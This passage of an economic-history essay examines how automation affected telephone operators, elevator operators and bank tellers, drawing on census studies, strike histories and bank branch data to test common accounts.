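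But operators did not all leave at the same rate. If a steady 40% had left each year, fewer than 1% would still have been in the job after ten years, yet in cities without a cutover roughly a quarter were. Many women evidently left within a year or two, while a minority stayed for much of their working lives. A hiring freeze would have shrunk the first group but left the second still working at the switchboard when the cutover came.

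### Incumbents ten years later

The table shows how a cutover affected women who were operators at the start of the decade, by their age at that time. Figures are in percentage points except in the last row. Figures in italics are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

| Ten years later | All | 16–20 | 21–25 | Over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone company operator | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
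| In another telephone company job | +1.0 | +1.4 | *+0.4* | *+2.3* |
| Operator in another industry | *+0.3* | *+0.5* | *+1.2* | *+0.5* |
| Working at all | −3.6 | *−2.8* | *−3.2* | −7.5 |
| Occupation score, if working | −5.4% | −5.9% | −6.4% | *−2.6%* |

A cutover reduced an operator's chance of still having the job by about a third. The effect was smallest for the youngest women, because few of them would have stayed anyway, and largest for women over 25. More than half of the women over 25 who lost the job through a cutover were no longer working ten years later. The effect on younger women's employment is smaller and less certain.

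These averages probably understate how a cutover affected women who were still working as operators when it happened. The study counts an operator as exposed if her city converted at any time in the following ten years. Many of the 1920 operators in a city that converted in 1929 had left the job long before, and including them dilutes the estimate.

A cutover made an operator less than half a percentage point more likely to be running an office building's switchboard ten years later, which could easily be chance. ETHW nevertheless repeats the common account that many displaced operators took such jobs. The jobs did exist, since private switchboards employed seven times as many people in 1940 as in 1920. Cutovers also had no visible effect on marriage among operators aged 25 or under, although newspapers said that displaced operators were marrying ("Cupid Beats Out Old Man Hunger", *Indianapolis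 Star*, 1925). Older single operators may have become more likely to marry, but the evidence is weak.

There is one survey from the time. In 1933 Ethel Best of the Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, reported on 78 displaced operators in two cities. Feigenbaum and Gross summarise what she found a year after the women lost their jobs:

| Situation after a year | Women |
|---|---|
| Back with the telephone company | 18 |
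| Shops | 10 |
| Clerical work | 8 |
| Private switchboards | 7 |
| Factories | 4 |
| Other work, including waitressing, nursing and beauty parlours | 4 |
| In none of these groups | 27 |

Some of the 18 had moved to exchanges in other cities, which was possible because cities converted in different years. Many of the women who found work had been unemployed first and earned less afterwards. Telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them jobs. The survey is small and has no comparison group, and with turnover so high, some of the 27 might have stopped working anyway. But it recorded spells of unemployment and cuts in pay, which two censuses ten years apart would miss.

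Pay is the weakest part of the census evidence because the census did not record wages until 1940. The study instead uses an occupation score, which is the median pay of all women in an occupation in 1940. In the regression, women who had been operators ten years earlier were in occupations that paid about 8% more than their neighbours' occupations if their city had no cutover, but only about 2% more if it had one. A cutover therefore lowered occupational pay by roughly 5% for the women who kept working, which was most of the advantage they had gained from being operators. The article's description suggests a larger gap of 13 points, with the scores of exposed operators falling by 5% and those of unexposed operators rising by 8%, but the regression supports only the smaller one.

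Occupation scores reflect what an occupation typically paid, not what each woman earned. If an operator with ten years' seniority became a newly hired typist, her score would hardly change, because the two occupations paid about the same, but her own pay might drop a lot. Women who had stopped working have no score. Both problems make the losses look smaller than they were, especially for older women. The only clear sign of hardship in the table for women over 25 is that fewer of them were working.

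### Women who came of age after the cutover

Later cohorts fared much better. After a cutover, the share of all young, white, American-born women who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share who worked in any job changed by only 0.03 points, from an average of about 40%. The shares who were in school or married did not change detectably either, so young women were not staying in school or marrying earlier because they couldn't find work.

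The estimate of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.43, so the likely range is about −0.8 to +0.9. That range includes a fall of 0.66, which would equal the entire loss in operator jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross say they can reject a loss of that size only at a little over the 10% significance level, which is weaker evidence than economists normally require. The best reading of the data is that employment did not fall, but this is not certain.

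Changes in young women's occupations give it some support. The table shows percentage-point changes in the share of working women in each occupation, with uncertain figures again in italics.

| Occupation | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone company operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | *+0.49* | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour workers | *+0.12* | *+0.11* |
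| Sales clerks | *+0.18* | *−0.02* |
| Other office clerks | *−0.21* | *−0.31* |

Some of this growth was inevitable, because the shares of all occupations must add up to 100% and the others have to rise when one shrinks. But the secretarial share among all those aged 16 to 25 rose by 0.52 percentage points and the restaurant share by 0.81. If the women who would have been operators had spread across other occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, the increases would have been only 0.18 and 0.06 points. Growth was concentrated in a few jobs that seem to have replaced switchboard work.

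The youngest women often ended up in worse jobs instead. Average occupation scores fell by about 2% among working women aged 16 to 20 and did not change noticeably among those aged 21 to 25. An earlier summary of the research, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), put the dividing line at about 19. Women aged 19 to 22 tended to find work that paid about as well as operating a switchboard, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in lower-paying jobs, such as waiting tables.

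### Why employment held up

Feigenbaum and Gross test six explanations for the stability of employment. The simplest is that wages fell until employers were willing to hire everyone. Using the 1940 census, they compare pay in cities with recent cutovers to pay elsewhere, and young women's pay to that of older women and men. They find no consistent fall, but their estimates can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction. The loss of 2% of young women's jobs probably wouldn't cut their wages by that much, and Feigenbaum and Gross could easily have missed a fall of 2% or 3%.

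The women might also have pushed other people out of work. Black women were at particular risk, because AT&T did not hire them as operators until after 1940 and they could have lost other jobs to white women. But the share of jobs held by young, white, American-born women did not rise in the occupations they moved into, as it should have if they had displaced other workers.

The dial itself did not create enough work to replace what it removed, either. The mechanics who maintained the new switches were nearly all men, and cutovers had no detectable effect on the share of working young women who held other jobs at telephone companies. The dial was also unlikely to have helped other businesses grow and hire, because telephone rates usually went up after a cutover and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. Feigenbaum and Gross also checked whether cutovers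 coincided with the arrival of electricity or motor vehicles, and found that the numbers of electricians, car mechanics and truck drivers did not jump at the same time.

They favour the remaining explanation, that other employers found new uses for the women the telephone companies no longer wanted. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement. The new use could be an old occupation in a new setting, as when doctors hired stenographers to take notes on patients, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in these years. Across the country, the top five industries for secretarial work employed 63% of secretarial workers in 1910 and 46% in 1940.

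In cities with a cutover, most of the extra secretarial jobs appeared in local industries that had employed no such workers up to 1900. This is the best direct evidence for reinstatement, and it fits the idea that lawyers and doctors had already wanted office staff but had been competing with the telephone company for them. However, Feigenbaum and Gross found no similar pattern in restaurant work, where more of the growth took place. Restaurants may just have hired more waitresses, perhaps at slightly lower pay. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that both explanations may be right, for different occupations. If pay did fall, automation also reduced the earnings of young women who had never thought of working at a switchboard.

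Office work was already expanding quickly before the dial arrived. About 20% of women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50% did by 1950. This growth does not bias the comparison, because cities that kept their operators had it too, but it does limit how widely the result applies. A common job disappeared while offices everywhere were hiring the same kind of young woman, at similar pay and with little experience required. A forecaster would have to check whether today's workers have comparable jobs open to them.

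The differences between cities also suggest that alternative jobs mattered. In cities with a lot of manufacturing, the loss of operator jobs tended to outweigh the growth of other work. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that this was because manufacturing employed mainly men, so these cities were less likely to create new office jobs for young women. Employment among young women also fell after cutovers in the cities hit hardest in the first years of the Depression, and the deeper the local slump, the larger the fall. Employers who are cutting staff have little reason to invent new uses for labour. The two results may partly overlap, since the Depression hit many factory towns hard.

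## How elevators lost their operators

Each building's owner decided separately when to let the elevator operators go, so there was no equivalent of the telephone cutover. No company tracked the change across the country as AT&T did for telephones. The evidence is mainly patents, trade journals, a few newspaper and magazine reports, and one census count per decade. People have filled the gaps with a popular story about frightened riders and a strike, and parts of that story are wrong.

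### What operators did and what replaced them

The operator of a manual elevator controlled the car with a lever. Stopping level with a floor took good timing, and a passenger could trip if the operator misjudged it. The operator also worked the doors, asked people where they were going, and watched for a light or listened for a buzzer that meant someone was waiting. If the car was full, the operator drove past them. In large buildings, a "starter" made sure cars left the lobby at regular intervals so that they didn't bunch together. Operators also gave directions, announced the departments in a store, noticed who came into the building, and calmed people down when the car got stuck.

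Engineers automated most of these tasks one at a time over nearly 70 years.

| Operator's task | Replacement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to a chosen floor | Push buttons | Designs from 1886, on sale for houses from 1898 |
| Stopping level with the floor | Automatic levelling | Early 1920s |
| Remembering stops and noticing calls | Signal control and collective control | Patents filed in 1925 |
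| Opening and closing doors | Power doors, then doors that sensed passengers | Mid-1920s, then about 1950 |
| Coordinating several cars | Automatic group dispatching | Simple form in 1925, rush-hour form about 1950 |
| Announcing floors and goods | Recorded voices | 1954–55 |
| Greeting and watching visitors | None | |

Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, begins with John Clark, a Boston engineer whose 1886 design required the rider to hold down a button until the car reached the right floor. In 1891, Andrew Coyle of Washington improved on this with a call button on each landing and a button for each floor that the rider pressed only once. Coyle's car could serve only one passenger or group at a time.

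The elevator maker Otis sold a push-button elevator for private houses from 1898. According to Elevator World, the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted science and engineering, inspected one in 1902 and explained why it was difficult to design. An attendant can use judgement when something unexpected happens. When untrained riders operate the elevator with nobody nearby to correct their mistakes, the designer has to provide for every combination of buttons and doors in advance.

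These elevators suited houses and small apartment buildings, but they could stop accurately only at low speeds. Automatic levelling solved that problem in the early 1920s. In 1925 three Otis engineers, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, applied for patents on cars that stored several calls and picked up everyone going the same way. In the version for large buildings, which Otis called signal control, an operator still pressed the floor buttons, worked the doors and started the car. Elevator World describes a May 1925 version with no operator. This system divided the calls among its cars and started extra cars when traffic grew.

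Passengers in the driverless version still had to follow eight steps, according to Gray, including opening and closing the doors by hand at both ends of the trip. Power doors already existed, but Otis put them on the cars that had operators. Gray suggests that the doors of the time may not have been safe without someone watching them.

Elevators without operators reached busy office buildings around 1950. According to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011), the first new office building with Otis's self-service system was the Atlantic Refining Company's in Dallas, and the California Company Building in New Orleans followed a few months later. In New Orleans, whenever one car left the first floor, another set off from the top to replace it. Time's *Goods & Services* describes a similar system at an insurance company in Evanston, Illinois, where an "electrical brain" favoured upward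 trips in the morning and downward trips at the end of the day. Otis said the system made self-service practical in busy office buildings for the first time.

### Why busy buildings kept operators

A bank of $N$ elevators that each carry $P$ people on a round trip of $T$ seconds can move $NP/T$ people a second. Suppose a building has six cars that each make ten stops in a 150-second round trip. If passengers who fumble with doors and buttons add three seconds to each stop, the trip takes 180 seconds, and the six cars carry only as many people as five did before. The owner would save six operators' wages but need another elevator shaft, which takes up rentable space on every floor. Otis (1960) made the same point in an advertisement for doors that sensed passengers and reversed before touching them: "Seconds saved at each elevator stop can add up to hours".

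Some busy buildings in the 1920s used dual control. Their owners paid operators to drive the cars during the morning, noon and evening rushes, when there were crowds to move, and passengers used the buttons the rest of the day. This counts against the theory that fear kept operators in their jobs, since a nervous rider would presumably be at least as nervous alone in the middle of the afternoon.

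Some people in the industry doubted that elevators without operators could handle crowds. Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, called them "not practical" for office buildings with heavy traffic when he applied for a patent in May 1950. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes his alternative, which put a television camera in each car and moved the operators to a console in the lobby, where they would ask passengers for their floors over a loudspeaker and press the buttons.

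Charles Lerch, who had left Otis to start his own company, worked on problems that operators had solved by looking. In 1953 he applied for patents on a light that warned people to stand clear when passengers were about to get off, and on a springy floor that detected when the car had no standing room left. A 12-storey building in San Antonio installed the warning lights while modernising its elevators in early 1954. Engineers were evidently still working on dispatching in busy buildings several years after the first offices with driverless elevators opened.

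### The 1945 strike and the popular account

Much of the popular account comes from Henn's radio report for NPR, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*. Henn dates the driverless elevator to 1900 and says that "people hated it". Gray, whom Henn interviewed, describes riders who stepped in, saw no operator and stepped straight out. According to Henn, a strike by New York's operators in 1945 led building owners to demand a change, and the industry then won riders over with advertisements, a soothing recorded voice and a large stop button.

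Later accounts simplified or added to this history. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* cites NPR for the claim that Americans took five decades to become comfortable with automatic elevators. *The dockworkers' strike ends for now* (Brice, 2024) presents the 1945 strike as part of a long resistance to the new technology.

The strike began on 24 September 1945 and involved 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers, according to the labour historian Joshua Freeman in *Working Class New York*. More than 1.5 million people missed work. *Liftmen Strike* (1945), a report from New York in the New Zealand newspaper *Timaru Herald*, reported 11,000 strikers in 975 buildings on the first morning. The same newspaper's *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945) put the number of affected buildings at 2,000 by the end of the second day.

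The lack of elevator service was only part of the reason people stayed away. About 250,000 garment workers stopped work, many because they refused to cross a picket line. Henn's figure of $100 million in lost taxes also seems wrong. Freeman gives $100 million as the estimated loss to the whole economy and says federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day, which would come to $48 million over six days.

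The strike was over the building owners' refusal to accept a contract that a War Labor Board panel had recommended, not over automation. Freeman notes that automatic elevators were still rare. An arbitrator eventually imposed terms that favoured the strikers. According to SEIU 32BJ's *Our History*, the union's own account, the settlement brought a ten-year peace agreement and an anti-discrimination policy.

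It is also doubtful that the strike led owners to automate. New York's operators had already struck in 1920, when about 17,000 walked out, and again in 1934 and 1936. Dominion's *Skyscraper Liftmen on Strike* (1943) describes thousands of office workers climbing the stairs at Radio City, a complex where 27,000 people worked. None of these strikes brought driverless cars to the city's office towers. The early examples of such cars were in Dallas, New Orleans and a suburb of Chicago. New York's owners also had a peace agreement that should have made another strike less likely until 1955.

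The best-documented response by employers was political. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the 1945 strikes, argues that mutual support among unions alarmed employers, who secured the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to restrict sympathy strikes and similar tactics. The strike may still have had some influence on automation, because it showed how much a few thousand operators could disrupt and ended in a settlement that made them more expensive to employ. But higher labour costs would have encouraged owners to automate whether or not a strike had caused them.

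### What closed the gap

In *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, Miller (2026) admits he told the popular story himself before looking into it. He finds that 25 years passed between the first elevator that could run without an operator and the first office tower with such elevators, and argues that four ordinary forces, rather than the strike, ended the delay.

Henn's gap is twice as long because he starts from an elevator for private houses. Miller's 25 years fits a start in 1925, with a driverless system that could coordinate several cars but still had hand-operated doors. Measured from the first system that could handle a morning rush, there was hardly any gap. The best-supported reason for the delay is therefore the technology itself. Until about 1950, nobody sold a driverless system that could do the job in an office tower, so owners were mostly not turning down a workable one.

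Owners could save on wages by installing driverless elevators. In 1927 an Otis employee told a convention of building managers that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year. The Evanston system cost 2.5% more to install than cars with operators. If a new set of elevators with operators cost $400,000, the driverless version would cost $10,000 more, which was a year's pay for ten operators at the 1927 rate. Operators' pay had presumably risen since then.

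That comparison applies to a new building. The owner of an older building whose hand-driven elevators still worked had to pay for a new system or at least a major modernisation, so it could make sense to keep the operators until the machinery wore out. Replacing the elevators would therefore take decades even if every owner wanted driverless ones and every rider trusted them. This would also explain why the number of operators fell slowly at first, although the pattern would be much the same if riders had gradually lost their fear.

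The effects of building codes and union contracts are harder to assess. Rules requiring an attendant in certain elevators would have slowed automation in the cities that had them, but it is unclear how many cities did or when they dropped the rules. Union contracts could have delayed automation by protecting operators' jobs for a time, or encouraged it by making each operator more expensive. The ten-year agreement in New York might have done both.

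### Were riders afraid?

The clearest evidence of fear comes from after 1950. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, another article by Gray, quotes a 1954 *New Yorker* report on the new National Distillers Building in New York. The magazine wrote that the public "remains leery of" self-service elevators, and that most elevators going into big new buildings were automatic but would have operators until owners were convinced that tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing". If that is accurate, some operators kept their jobs for a while only because passengers were wary of using automatic elevators alone.

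Manufacturers spent money on the problem the *New Yorker* had joked about. Westinghouse fitted one of the building's ten elevators with its "Phantom Voice", which played recordings from a tape machine. Otis introduced a rival, Elevoice, in June 1955. It could also announce the goods on each floor of a department store, which had been part of the operator's job.

The recordings mostly gave riders instructions, such as to press a button, let go of the doors or step back. One message offered reassurance: "Be calm; a protective device is now in operation". *Engineering News-Record*, a trade magazine, described Elevoice as a way to prevent confusion during the change from operators to automatic cars. Confused passengers hold up an elevator even if they aren't frightened, so the voices were probably meant as much to keep elevators moving as to calm riders.

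Other reassuring features were much older than Henn's account implies. Cyprien Mailloux, an electrical engineer, included stop buttons in a design he patented in 1895. An Otis brochure from January 1902 has drawings of girls operating an elevator and the claim that "a child can operate the car with entire safety". The control panel it shows also has a stop button. By the mid-1950s, a stranded passenger could also speak to an engineer through the car's loudspeaker, and Henn mentions an emergency telephone.

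There is little evidence on whether any of this worked. The National Distillers Building had one talking elevator and nine silent ones, which would have allowed a reasonable experiment, but nobody seems to have recorded which cars people avoided. Neither Otis nor Westinghouse published figures on how many people refused to ride before and after it installed the voices.

There is even less evidence of fear before 1945. Gray describes people walking out of driverless cars, but the account in the NPR report includes no date or place. Households were buying push-button elevators at the time, though people who buy an elevator for their own home are probably less nervous than the average office visitor. Riders did have good reason to fear a hand-driven elevator without a trained operator. During the 1920 strike, tenants and other amateurs ran the cars, and newspapers reported several deaths.

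Operators had their critics. A 1926 article in *The American Architect* complained of apartment-house operators who loafed in the hallways and forgot to stop. The *New Yorker* said it would choose a talking elevator over a talking operator "every time", because the elevator would not tell jokes or sell sweepstakes tickets. Some riders were clearly uneasy in the early 1950s, and this may have kept operators in automatic cars for a few years, but it is a poor explanation for why operators stayed in the decades before that.

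### Operators after 1950

The Census Bureau counted elevator operators in every census from 1900 to 1970.

| Year | Elevator operators |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

The number of elevator operators rose more than sevenfold in the half-century after Otis began selling push-button elevators, because busy elevators still needed operators and more tall buildings were going up. Once busy elevators could run without operators, new buildings no longer added jobs. The number of operators fell by an average of about 2% a year in the 1950s, allowing for a small change in the census definition, and 7% a year in the 1960s.

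In December 1952, elevator operators told the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that it would be "many, many years" before automatic elevators replaced them. They were partly right. The number of operators in 1960 was still about four-fifths of what it had been in 1950, and in 1970 it was well over a third.

No study appears to have followed elevator operators from one census to the next, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with telephone operators, so we don't know how many lost their jobs, how long they were out of work or what they earned afterwards. We can only estimate roughly. If operators typically stayed for 30 years, about 3% would retire each year, so owners as a group could have managed the decline of the 1950s without dismissing anyone. The decline of the 1960s was too fast for retirement alone to explain, though some operators would also have left for other jobs.

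Operators lost their jobs one building at a time. An owner who automated six elevators had no work for their six operators the next day, no matter how many operators elsewhere in the city were about to retire. A large employer could move its displaced operators to other jobs, but a small one might have had none to offer.

Other jobs in the same buildings were growing. Between 1960 and 1970, the number of guards, watchmen and doorkeepers rose by 70,000, from 259,000 to 329,000, while 40,000 operators' jobs disappeared. The number of janitors and sextons rose from 785,000 to 1.3 million. An operator who knew the building and its tenants would have been a natural candidate for some of this work. But these figures show only that there were jobs to apply for, and the pay may have been worse.

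Age and race would have affected an operator's chances of finding other work, but the national totals don't record either. Some employers gave the job to people who could not do heavier work, such as injured veterans, and these operators may have struggled to find anything else. The anti-discrimination policy in the 1945 settlement suggests that unequal treatment was a serious issue in the trade, but it doesn't show how Black and white operators fared when the work disappeared. A follow-up study would have to separate the two groups, because operators had more to lose from automation if other employers turned them away because of their race.

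Local 32B, the union that striking elevator operators founded in 1934, outlasted their job and still had 42,801 members in 1976, according to Reuther Library's *Local 32B Headquarters, 1954* (2008). It survived because it also represented doormen, porters and other building workers. This may have helped displaced operators move into those jobs, but we can't tell from membership figures whether it did. Freeman writes that New York's unions in general had less success in preserving blue-collar jobs for future generations. Young people who might once have become operators had to look for other work, and nobody has measured how they did either.

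A few operators remain, and they show that an employee's presence was the hardest part of the job to automate. In 2017 more than 50 New York buildings still had operators, mostly in expensive apartment districts. The city's subway automated the elevators at five deep stations in upper Manhattan in the 1970s but kept attendants in them. The transit agency later cut their number, but in 2007 and 2018 it dropped plans to remove the last ones after residents, politicians or the union objected. Passengers could press the buttons themselves, but many wanted an employee there when they shared a closed car with strangers.

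### The only one of 271 occupations

Elevator operators are famous today in large part because Bessen examined 271 occupations in the 1950 census and found that only theirs had disappeared mostly because of automation. News reports usually give the total as 270, as in the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated*. According to Fox News, 32 other occupations disappeared because demand for them fell and five because their technology became obsolete.

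Bessen's point was about partial automation, which can add jobs if demand grows enough, as it did in the cotton mills. Elevator operators are his example of complete automation, which cannot add jobs, and the only one he found in a 60-year period.

The count is a poor measure of how many people lost work to machines. An occupation counts as a survivor whether it grew or lost most of its workers. Telephone operators are counted as survivors, and so are farmers, although the number of farmers and farm managers fell from 4.4 million in 1950 to 1.4 million in 1970, partly because of machinery. Elevator operators were only about one in 600 American workers in 1950, so the one occupation that automation eliminated accounted for very few of the jobs that automation affected.

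The result also depends on how Bessen sorts the causes. He classes the disappearance of telegraph operators as obsolescence because people stopped sending telegrams, though for an operator, losing work to the telephone was not obviously better than losing it to an automatic telegraph. The result depends on census categories too, because the bureau merges occupations that become very small. Bessen checked which occupations had been renamed or absorbed into a broader group, but an occupation can vanish from the list while some people still do the work, as elevator operators do.

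Bessen does not count self-service as automation either. In his example, an airline ticket kiosk moves work from the agent to the traveller without necessarily reducing it. By that standard, replacing elevator operators was only partly automation. Under signal control, the operator's main remaining tasks were to press the floor buttons, work the doors and start the car. Machines took over the doors and the starting, while passengers took over the buttons.

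## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

A cash machine, like a push-button elevator, lets customers do part of an employee's work. Push-button elevators eventually made operators unnecessary, but banks kept employing tellers for decades after cash machines arrived. The number of tellers in the United States rose from about 500,000 in 1985 to 608,000 in 2007, while roughly 300,000 new cash machines went into service. Bessen made tellers the standard example of an occupation that automation did not shrink.

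Public figures have drawn opposite lessons from cash machines. In June 2011 President Barack Obama cited them as an example of how businesses manage with fewer workers, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). J. D. Vance, as vice president, told the *New York Times* that there were more bank tellers than when the cash machine was invented. Schickling (*Vanguard Chief Economist*, August 2026) used tellers to question the prediction that AI will permanently eliminate jobs.

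Bessen's explanation of why the job survived depends partly on a statistic he seems to have misread. Teller employment has also fallen by more than 40% since 2007.

### How cash machines spread

Before cash machines, customers had to see a teller to withdraw money, check a balance or move money between accounts. The Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology* dates the first American machine to 1968. Conversable Economist gives the more common date of 1969, when Chemical Bank installed one at a branch on Long Island.

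*Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) describes how cash machines work. The machine reads the account number from a magnetic stripe on the customer's card, checks the balance with the bank's central computer, and pays out cash or accepts a deposit. The earliest machines sometimes kept the card or paid out the wrong amount, and few people used them. IBM engineers spent several years making the technology more reliable, but the company then left the market to Diebold, which made safes and bank vaults.

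In 1977 Citibank, then the second-largest deposit bank in the country, spent a reported $50 million on installing cash machines in its branches. The *New York Times* visited a branch in Queens and found that most customers "preferred to wait in line a few moments" for a teller.

| Year | Cash machines in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1975 | about 7,000 |
| 1985 | 60,000 |
| 1990 | about 100,000 |
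| 2000 | about 320,000 |
| 2002 | 352,000 |
| 2015 | about 400,000 |

The figures for 1985 and 2002 come from Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), and those for 1990 and 2015 come from Conversable Economist. The other two are Oks's figures for machines per million people multiplied by the population at the time. The number of machines passed half its 2015 level in the 1990s, which gives an adoption lag of 21 to 30 years, counted from the machine on Long Island. Growth slowed sharply after 2002.

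### What won customers over

Bank customers could usually choose between a cash machine and a teller in the same building, whereas telephone subscribers had to start dialling on the night of the cutover. Growing use of cash machines is therefore better evidence of what customers wanted than growing use of dial telephones. It is harder to say which of the machine's advantages persuaded customers, because nobody seems to have measured each one separately.

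Longer hours were probably the most important change cash machines brought. A machine on an outside wall could serve customers all night and at weekends, when tellers were not working. Bankrate cites a June 1982 article in the *Monthly Labor Review*, a US government journal, which found that the machines had lengthened banking hours without eliminating teller jobs.

The machines were also faster. Oks says a machine could do in 30 seconds what took a teller at least a few minutes. The customers in Queens still preferred to wait for a teller, so speed may not have mattered much until people were used to the machines.

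Shared networks then gave the machines an advantage tellers could not match. *Global ATM Banking* (Hueter and Craig, 1998) describes customers withdrawing cash from machines their own bank did not own, sometimes in countries where it had no office. Each bank that joined a network made the card more useful to the customers of every other member. Banks charged fees for many of these withdrawals, and customers evidently thought the convenience was worth paying for.

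Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* also credits Congress, which passed a law protecting customers whose cards were stolen or misused. Customers reasonably feared that a thief could use a machine to empty their accounts, and the law addressed that fear more directly than any improvement to the machine could have.

### Bessen's explanation

Bessen wrote in an article for the IMF (2015) that cash machines allowed a bank to run a branch with fewer people. Between 1988 and 2004, he wrote, the number of tellers needed in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the new branches needed tellers too.

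Tellers also spent less of the day handling cash and more of it selling credit cards, loans and investments. Scott Peters, a sales manager at the Ohio bank KeyCorp, said in American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage* that the company was trying to move tellers "into value-added services and away from the transactions". A teller who brings in new business is worth employing even if a machine pays out most of the cash.

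MIT economist David Autor gives a similar account in a passage that Oks quotes. He says the number of urban bank branches rose by more than 40% over the same period, and that deregulation encouraged some of the growth.

These figures don't fully explain why employment held up. A fall from 20 to 13 tellers per branch is a 35% cut, the same as in the imaginary 500-branch chain described earlier, which needed 54% more branches to keep all its staff. With only 40% more branches, urban banks would have employed about 9% fewer tellers. Either another factor kept employment up, or the figures don't measure what they appear to.

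### What the Federal Reserve economists counted

Bessen's figures almost certainly come from Hannan and Hanweck's *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (2008), which reports that an average urban branch of a commercial bank had about 20 employees in 1988, 16 in 1994 and a little over 13 in 2004. Bessen's article has the same numbers for the same years, but Hannan and Hanweck counted all employees, including managers, loan officers and clerks.

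Hannan and Hanweck could not count tellers separately with their data. The Census Bureau reports how many bank offices in each county have one to four employees, how many have five to nine, and so on. They assumed that each office had the number of employees at the midpoint of its range, and left out offices with 100 or more because these were probably headquarters.

The numbers are too large to be counts of tellers. Bankers' Hotline (1997) gives an official count of 57,788 bank branches at the end of 1996. At 16 tellers each, they would have employed about 925,000. American Banker reports a bankers' association count of 443,000 tellers at the end of 1995, or fewer than eight per branch.

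These data can't show how far the number of tellers per branch fell. Cash machines probably replaced some tellers, but banks were also computerising their bookkeeping and cheque processing. Moving that work out of branches would reduce the average number of employees per branch even if every teller stayed.

The number of commercial bank branches is misleading too. It was 39% higher in 2006 than in 1988, but savings associations, or thrifts (which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers), closed or sold many of their branches. When a commercial bank bought a thrift, the thrift's branches added to the commercial total even though no new branch had opened.

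| Change in the United States | |
|---|---|
| Commercial bank branches, 1988–2006 | +39% |
| Commercial bank and thrift branches together, 1988–2006 | +12% |
| Population, 1988–2005 | +21% |
| Real disposable income, 1988–2005 | +66% |

With thrifts included, the number of branches grew, but branches per person fell by about 7% over the period. One would not expect this fall if cheaper branches had greatly increased demand for them.

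It also makes the puzzle about employment worse. The average urban thrift branch had about 13 employees in 1988 and 12 in 2004. If commercial banks had 60–80% of all branches in 1988, the total number of people working in branches fell by roughly 16–20%. This estimate is crude because it applies urban averages to the whole country, but rural branches shrank by a similar amount.

### Why banks opened branches

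Hannan and Hanweck wanted to know why some places gained more branches than others. They followed more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004. Leaving out two smaller influences, migration and traffic, their main equation is

$$\ln B_{mt} = \beta_1 \ln P_{mt} + \beta_2 \ln y_{mt} + \beta_3 \ln r_{mt} + \beta_4 \ln H_{mt} + \beta_5 D_{mt} + u_m + v_t + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

$B_{mt}$ is the number of bank and thrift branches in market $m$ in year $t$. $P$ is population, $y$ is real income per person, $r$ is the average return that local banks earn on their assets, and $H$ measures how much a few institutions dominate the market. $D$ is 1 if the state lets banks open branches anywhere within its borders and 0 otherwise. The explanatory variables are measured in the year before $t$. $u_m$ stands for permanent differences between markets, $v_t$ for anything that affects the whole country in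 a given year, and $\varepsilon$ for everything unexplained.

| Change in a local market | Branches in urban markets | Branches in rural markets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more people | +7% | +5% |
| 10% higher real income per person | +6% | +2% |
| State removes limits on branching | about +10% | about +5% |
| 10% higher return on banks' assets | +3% | +1% |

Markets dominated by a few institutions had fewer branches. Cities where traffic got worse gained more branches, presumably because people became less willing to drive across town to a bank.

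States once restricted how many branches a bank could open and where. Illinois was one of the stricter states. After it loosened its rules, the number of banking offices there rose by about 66% between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27% for commercial bank offices nationally. Oks points out that the law did not treat cash machines as branches. A bank could therefore install a machine where it was not allowed to open a branch, and in those places the machine substituted for the branch.

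The equation can't measure the effect of cash machines, because they spread across the whole country at the same time and $v_t$ absorbs any such nationwide change. But its estimates can show roughly how much branch growth other factors leave unexplained. Applied to national growth in population and income, the urban estimates imply about 38% more branches and the rural ones about 17%, even before allowing for deregulation. The actual increase was 12%. Something seems to have held the number of branches down, most likely the collapse of many thrifts and possibly cash machines. Estimates from local differences may not apply well to the whole country, but they leave no obvious extra growth for cheaper staffing to explain.

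One result does support Bessen. Staff per branch tended to fall most in markets where the number of branches grew fastest. Hannan and Hanweck suggest that banks may want more branches when each needs fewer people, which is Bessen's explanation. They also suggest that new branches may have been smaller than old ones, like the counters banks were opening in supermarkets. They do not claim to know which change caused the other.

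### Did cash machines create teller jobs?

Bank branches were multiplying well before most banks had cash machines. Bankers' Hotline reports that the number of branches rose over 25 years from 21,839 to 57,788 in 1996. Unless branches grew much faster than Hannan and Hanweck's figures suggest, more than half of that increase came before 1988. The 1982 article that Bankrate describes attributed the rising demand for tellers to suburban growth and new branches, when the country had fewer than 60,000 cash machines.

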